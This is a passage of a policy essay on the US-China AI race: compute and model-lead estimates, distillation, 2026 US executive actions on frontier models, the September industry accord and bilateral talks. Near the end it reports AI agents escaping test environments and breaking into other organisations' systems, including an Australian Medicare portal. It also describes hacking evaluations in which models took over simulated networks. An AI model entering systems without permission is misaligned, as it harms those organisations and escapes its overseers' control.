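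Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which makes a comparison of two sites less likely to mislead. Chip production is similarly lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth of the computing power that Nvidia does. Huawei's main constraint today is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's chips to pull further ahead of Huawei's by then.

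Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that this gives them the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its own controls unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. California's SB 1047, which people opposed in the name of the race, contained a similar requirement and so might have helped protect the American lead.

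An H100-equivalent also measures peak speed, which a chip with bad software or too little memory rarely reaches. This shortfall matters more for training a new model than for running a finished one. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as only beginning to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines several claims, including one by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*.

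### How far behind Chinese models are

The lead in chips is enormous. The lead in models is much smaller, and estimates of it vary a good deal.

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Those figures run to the end of 2025.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the American lead is hard to measure in months because the best scores jump when companies release new models. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly less in March, and OpenAI's o3 slightly more in April. The gap was therefore four months measured from Google's model, or just over three measured from OpenAI's. But the models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek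 released between September and early December still scored about 145. By early December, Chinese developers were at a level that American ones had passed more than seven months earlier. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

Points on the index don't convert neatly into months either. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months. But Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were 8 points behind the best closed ones but only four months behind on average. OpenAI took about eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

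The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

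DeepSeek's own results showed the same model performing as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek can both be right, because they used different tests. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so the unpublished tests are probably the better guide. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

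Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Abiri relied on older figures from the previous edition, which showed a drop from 9.3% to 1.7%. These percentages mean less than they seem to. They compare ratings from a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would be exactly as far apart as before, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%.

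The lead has also gone up and down during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may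 fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) now describes a gap of up to nine months.

A lead of roughly four to nine months fits most of this evidence. This estimate covers only models the public can use, and laboratories in either country may have better ones they haven't released.

### How capabilities spread

America's large advantage in chips has produced a surprisingly small lead in models. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and scored only 2.4 points lower, with less than a hundredth of the training computation. The figure for Grok is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would have used far less computation.

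This is partly because the first developer to reach a level of capability has to find out what works, while the next can skip most of the failures. Developers also learn from open-weight models, which they can examine and train further. The best American models are closed, so open weights currently spread Chinese capabilities to the rest of the world more than they spread American ones to China.

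Distillation works on closed models. A developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this to an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tests support the accusation. That would make sense if the Anthropic model refused to answer hacking questions, leaving less to copy, but Moonshot might also have concentrated on other skills. American companies are now making distillation harder. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (产联社CLS, 2026) lists this among the reasons the United States is pulling ahead again, along with China's shortage of computing power.

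People also take knowledge, and sometimes files, out of American companies. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Rendall and colleagues discuss some analysts who think espionage could make any American advantage short-lived.

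If AI models are easy to copy, a safety rule can lengthen a lead. SB 53, for example, makes companies publish how they guard their model weights. A company that tightens its security as a result may lose a little time but keep its rivals several months further behind.

### When a few months could be decisive

A lead of a few months can give a country a lasting advantage in hacking, although critics sometimes argue that such a lead is worthless because it soon disappears. In July 2026, the AI security institutes of Britain and the United States tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government with exclusive use of such a model for four months could break into a rival's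 networks and leave hidden access that outlasted its lead. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems.

A lead of a few months is also useful for defence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this time to find and repair flaws before anybody can download a model that exploits them. But they get this time only if the leading developer controls who uses its model. If the company released it to everyone without safeguards, attackers could use it from the first day, so the security premise fails here even though the lead is valuable.

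Weaker models can also partly compensate by being cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A short lead also matters more if AI accelerates AI research. Suppose American models improve by 14 points a year and Chinese models are seven months behind, a gap of about 8 points. If AI then doubles the pace of American research, and Chinese developers get the same boost seven months later, they will still be seven months behind, but the gap will be about 16 points. If the pace keeps rising, the capability gap will keep growing even though the time lag stays the same.

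Some analysts fear that the leader in such a race could neutralise an opponent's nuclear deterrent by learning to find its missile submarines or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. The disagreement matters for the lead premise because a rival that kept its deterrent could survive being a few months behind.

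### What a delay does to a lead

Suppose the United States leads by L months, and a rule delays American developers by d months without delaying Chinese developers. The new lead is L − d months, so China comes first only if d is greater than L.

This is simple for a single delay, but most rules apply to every model, so the effect depends on whether a developer can work on its next model while it waits to release the previous one. If it can, the lead shrinks by d months and stays there, but if it can't, the lead shrinks by another d months with each generation. The table assumes a seven-month lead and four months of work on each generation.

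| Delay for each model | Developer works while it waits | Developer stops while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| None, as under SB 53 | US leads by 7 months | US leads by 7 months |
| Two weeks | US leads by 6.5 months | China first at the 15th generation, after about five and a half years |
| Two months | US leads by 5 months | China first at the fourth generation, after almost two years |
| Eight months | China leads by 1 month | China first at the first generation |

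Real developers work on several models at once, so the middle column is usually closer to the truth. The right-hand column better fits a rule that made them stop training.

Chinese developers may lose time as well. If they lose r months, the American lead becomes L − d + r. They might lose that time waiting for their own government's approval or waiting to distil the American model. In the extreme case, where they can't advance until they have copied that model, r equals d, and a rule that delays public release doesn't change the lead.

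Supporters of the race argument can best reply that coming first isn't enough. If defenders need five months to repair their software and the lead is five and a half, a one-month delay makes the lead too short, even though America is still ahead. If the minimum useful lead is M months, the rule does damage once L − d + r falls below M. Supporters then have to say what M is and why. L is uncertain too. A rule that set America back six months would put China first if the lead were four months, but not if it were seven.

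### The missile gap

Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In February 1960, they lowered the forecast to between 140 and 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

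Then American satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now usually put the number at four. The United States had dozens of missiles by then, so the gap was in America's favour.

The early estimates were so wrong partly because analysts had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories had built, so they counted how many the factories could build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for some of the highest figures. The United States continued its build-up after the estimates were corrected, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

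The precedent is a good reason to distrust claims about China's progress when they come from companies that want chips, contracts or lighter rules, and to trust physical evidence, such as Horinger's cooling towers, more than speeches. But the parallel is imperfect, because most published estimates already put the United States ahead in AI, and intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In September 1949, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, with the help of a design its spies had stolen from the United States.

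## The United States begins testing frontier models in 2026

In its first year, the Trump administration treated AI safety rules mainly as an obstacle to staying ahead of China. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, ordering federal agencies to review their actions under Biden's AI order and undo any that hindered American dominance. The AI Action Plan followed in July, with an introduction in which Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio called it a "roadmap to victory".

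The plan also recommended that CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Testing was voluntary. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing before release since 2024, and many of their competitors later did the same. The government could therefore test some models before release, but it had no established way to make a company delay one.

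The US administration had based its AI policy on the security premise. In 2026, it had to deal with American models that were very good at breaking into computers.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided on its own to give it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear how much better it was at finding them.

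The White House then began to plan its own oversight of AI, and some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. By late May it had drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

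The race argument stopped a federal safety measure only briefly. On June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main concession shortened the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

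The order sets up a process with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, uses classified tests to measure a model's hacking abilities. Its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

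The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Under another clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

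A developer might lose no time, because the government's 30 days can overlap with the developer's own final tests. But the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

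Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that officials who begin by checking a model's security might go on to control its content. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the order laid the groundwork for a licensing system and objected to the secrecy. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they can't find out how the government will judge the models they build.

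### Two models withdrawn

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department suspended all foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been released three days earlier. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

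Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

Anthropic's customers therefore lost access to two models for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch slipped by at least 12 days. Both delays were short compared with an American lead of roughly four to nine months. But California's SB 53 has never delayed a company at all, and the administration, which argues that state AI laws could make America lose the race, had already joined a lawsuit against Colorado's. The Anthropic directive may also have slowed research, since developers now use AI models for much of the work of building new ones,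 and the company's foreign researchers were not allowed to use its best models.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) uses the race argument against these restrictions, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and export competing models. The point about exports is convincing. A bank in Germany or Japan had just learned that Washington could switch off an American model overnight. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that the bank runs on its own computers, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

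Others objected mainly to how the government had acted. The Brennan Center (2026) described the ban on foreign users as "chaotic". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS reprints, that officials had dismissed the risks and so hired none of the experts they needed. The result, he said, was an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve.

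If Khan is right, deregulation in 2025 contributed to the delays of 2026. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes that order's demands on AI and cloud companies as small compared with what the Trump administration has since built. A government that had spent those 17 months reading test reports might have needed only a few days to judge Fable 5. Nobody can know, though, and Biden's officials might also have been slow.

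The events of June also provide some evidence on whether a country in an AI race could stop its own developers in an emergency, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. Washington stopped a release almost immediately, but it did so by restricting who could use finished models. It has not yet tried to stop a company from training one.

### What is voluntary, binding or secret

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In September, the legal group Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists questions outsiders still couldn't answer in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether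 it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

| Measure | Force on developers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Voluntary | That it takes place, and some results |
| NSA benchmarks | None directly, but they decide which models the framework covers | Nothing, because they are classified |
| Framework for early access | Voluntary on paper | The outline in the June order, but not the framework itself |
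| June 12 export controls | Binding until June 30 | The companies' and officials' accounts |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | A government request that OpenAI accepted | OpenAI's announcement |
| September accord | Voluntary | The full text |

Conner calls this a de facto licensing system and makes the case at greater length in his Center for American Progress article. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but says that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. Companies can decline to take part, but what happened to Anthropic may discourage them.

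Just Security argues that the June order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing, because it invoked no statute that would allow such a requirement, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The Commerce Department instead used its powers over exports, which for 19 days had much the same effect.

Conner's description fits June very well, but it's harder to say whether it fits the months since. Developers have released stronger models, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government held any of them back, so the system could be working as a licence or could have become a formality.

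People on different sides of the debate over AI regulation fear that presidents will abuse this power. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory testing, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it had been fighting the Defense Department since February over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk".

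That feud could also explain June 12, and if it did, the episode would be much weaker evidence about security. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this explanation, because OpenAI was on better terms with the government and had signed a contract for classified work with the same department. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, as long as they must disclose their use of the power and courts can review it.

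### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with OpenAI represented by its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

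1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

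The accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

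In some respects the accord goes further than California law, since California never enacted the outside audits proposed there. In 2026, a president who often cites the AI race asked the same industry for audits and got them. He evidently doesn't think audits would make America lose its lead, though he may think audits that a court could enforce would.

It's too early to say how demanding the audits will be. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly to avoid that problem, but those rules carried fines, while a company that misses the White House's deadlines will face only embarrassment.

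### Whether to slow down

None of these measures sets a speed for AI development. In July, employees of AI companies had asked Washington to back an international effort to pace it. Mark Zuckerberg wanted to go faster, and his August 10 essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By this reasoning, a safety rule that slows only American companies does the same damage as letting China speed up, because what matters is the gap between the two countries.

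In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with the industry on governing the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Axios reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

Trump rejected it. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. The New York Times summed up his position as the view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. The argument has some merit, because a president can act within days against a model that turns out to be dangerous and leave the rest alone, whereas a law binds safe and dangerous models alike and may be out of date when it takes effect. The events of June showed both the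 speed and the secrecy of such discretion. But companies have to plan around one man's judgement, and the argument assumes that every future president will also be smart.

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

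Amodei accepts a large part of the race argument. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He disagrees with Trump about what to do with a lead. Like Aschenbrenner, he would give up some of it to develop AI more cautiously, and he thinks it is time to do so.

Whether the United States would keep its lead over China under Amodei's plan depends on how much work developers can do during the 90-day wait. Suppose the lead is seven months and each generation of models takes four months to build. If the wait stopped all work, China would be ahead by the third generation. But Amodei's speed limit would only keep the newest model out of the research. People and older models could continue, so the loss would be smaller, though it would grow as developers relied more on their newest models. The plan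 depends on export controls to lengthen the lead, so Trump's decision to sell China H200 chips makes it riskier. Jensen Huang, who wants to sell those chips, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year.

Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other things irrelevant, the country that built it may not control it. This objection applies equally to Trump and Zuckerberg, and Amodei at least proposes to do something about control.

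*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, usually by imposing costs that a large company can bear and a new competitor can't. The charge has some force against compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, since Anthropic already has evaluators and a start-up would have to find the money and staff for them. It makes less sense as an objection to the speed limit, which would most hurt whichever company had the best model by letting others catch up. Anthropic is one of the leaders, and a company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that.

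Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. According to the magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Reason opposes the bill and argues that it would criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban on self-improving AI his priority for the next Congress.

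The case for a ban is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one first protects nobody, and exempting careful developers only affects whose system escapes control. The usual reply is that China would carry on. That is a good reason to seek China's agreement, but it doesn't show that the United States would be safer building a superintelligence than not building one. Whether it would be safer depends on how likely a careful developer is to keep control. Amodei believes that safe development is possible and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

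### Who gains from a few months' lead

The best evidence for the security premise is that an American company, Anthropic, developed Mythos. Anthropic could withhold the model from the public and give it to defenders first. If a Chinese company had reached the same level first and published the weights, attackers and defenders would have got them on the same day, and the American government could have done nothing about it.

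Frontier models have improved at attacking computer networks since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On December 1, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series whose release the government had limited in June, never took over that network.

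AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, against a network that nobody was actively defending, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A criminal using the public version would find it much harder to break into an alert company. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, the gap AISI found earlier in 2026, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to the Astra models, without working safeguards, by about mid-2027. American hospitals and banks have until then to use the closed models to repair their systems.

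The lead helps defenders only if they get the models before attackers do. Anthropic arranged this early access in April by restricting its release, and the June order makes it government policy.

If a review delayed American developers by a full month, a seven-month lead over China would shrink to six, but defenders would get the model a month before the public. That seems worthwhile for protection against hackers, because a six-month lead is nearly as useful as a seven-month one and a month's head start is far better than none. It seems less worthwhile for a government that wants to use the model to attack a rival, because every month of lead matters for that. The NSA both defends networks and spies on foreign ones, so early access may also help it act against foreign networks, although the order mentions only defence.

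Fast release also makes models easier to copy. A rival can't distil a model until it can query it, so Chinese developers probably can't train on a model's answers during a month when only trusted partners have access. But each partner and government office with access is another place from which somebody could steal the model. The June order provides for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, though its effectiveness depends on the unpublished details.

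Early access wouldn't have prevented some of the harm AI agents have already done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

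These failures happened during testing, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent them, and a longer lead over China wouldn't have helped Australia. Only the first layer of the September accord deals with them directly, by asking companies to control what models do during training. Racing makes such incidents more likely if it leaves developers less time to secure their test environments. Nobody has shown that haste caused the failures at these three companies, but Basu cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organisations' computers.

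## Attempts at rules that bind rivals together

A government that drops a safety rule because its rival might drop one gives the rival the same excuse. Critics of the race argument conclude that race pressure is a reason for a joint rule, since neither country can relieve the pressure alone. In the two-team model described earlier, both teams did better when a rule bound them both than when there was no rule.

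Much of the race argument doesn't apply to a coordinated rule, meaning one that rivals adopt together or on condition that the others do. A rule that delays American and Chinese developers equally doesn't change the American lead. The main objection must then be that the rival will refuse or cheat, which is the no-deal premise. Supporters of the race argument can add that negotiations take years, and that a country that keeps its own rules in the meantime puts only its own developers at a disadvantage. But a country with no rules has little to offer in negotiations and no officials experienced in carrying out a deal.

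### Declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

The United States and China first signed the same text on frontier AI in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Bletchley Declaration, backed by 28 countries and the EU, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It imposed no obligations on governments or companies.

The summit did lead Britain and the United States to set up the institutes that now test frontier models. It also led a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to begin publishing an international report on AI's risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers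 to publish and follow a framework. Voluntary international promises like these have so far become binding only where a legislature has written them into law.

Governments found it harder to reach agreement. China didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the United States and Britain didn't sign the Paris declaration of 2025. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the summit in Delhi. It dealt largely with spreading AI's benefits, and its initiatives were voluntary, so countries that disagreed about most other AI policy could still sign it.

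The United Nations has gone further in building institutions, but not in making rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

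In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. The proposal stressed shared standards and help for poorer countries, but set no limits on AI developers.

China's support for these bodies is weak evidence that it would accept inspections, because it gains influence from them and gives up almost nothing. But the record also doesn't support the premise that no deal is possible, at least in its usual form. Since 2025, the United States has refused joint texts more often than China has. Nobody has formally offered either country a binding rule on frontier models, so neither has turned one down.

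### Washington and Beijing since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

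That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of late 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was a statement, not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. Neither government had to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

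The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US president. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks, but they signed nothing on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Expectations for the first meeting were low. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that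 Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments differed on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) kept to "AI".

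More important, the announcements left out details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz found no definition of an incident serious enough to report, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two countries use the November round to define grades of risk and decide which incidents to report and how quickly. It also suggested setting consequences for failing to report, which would make the hotline closer to a rule.

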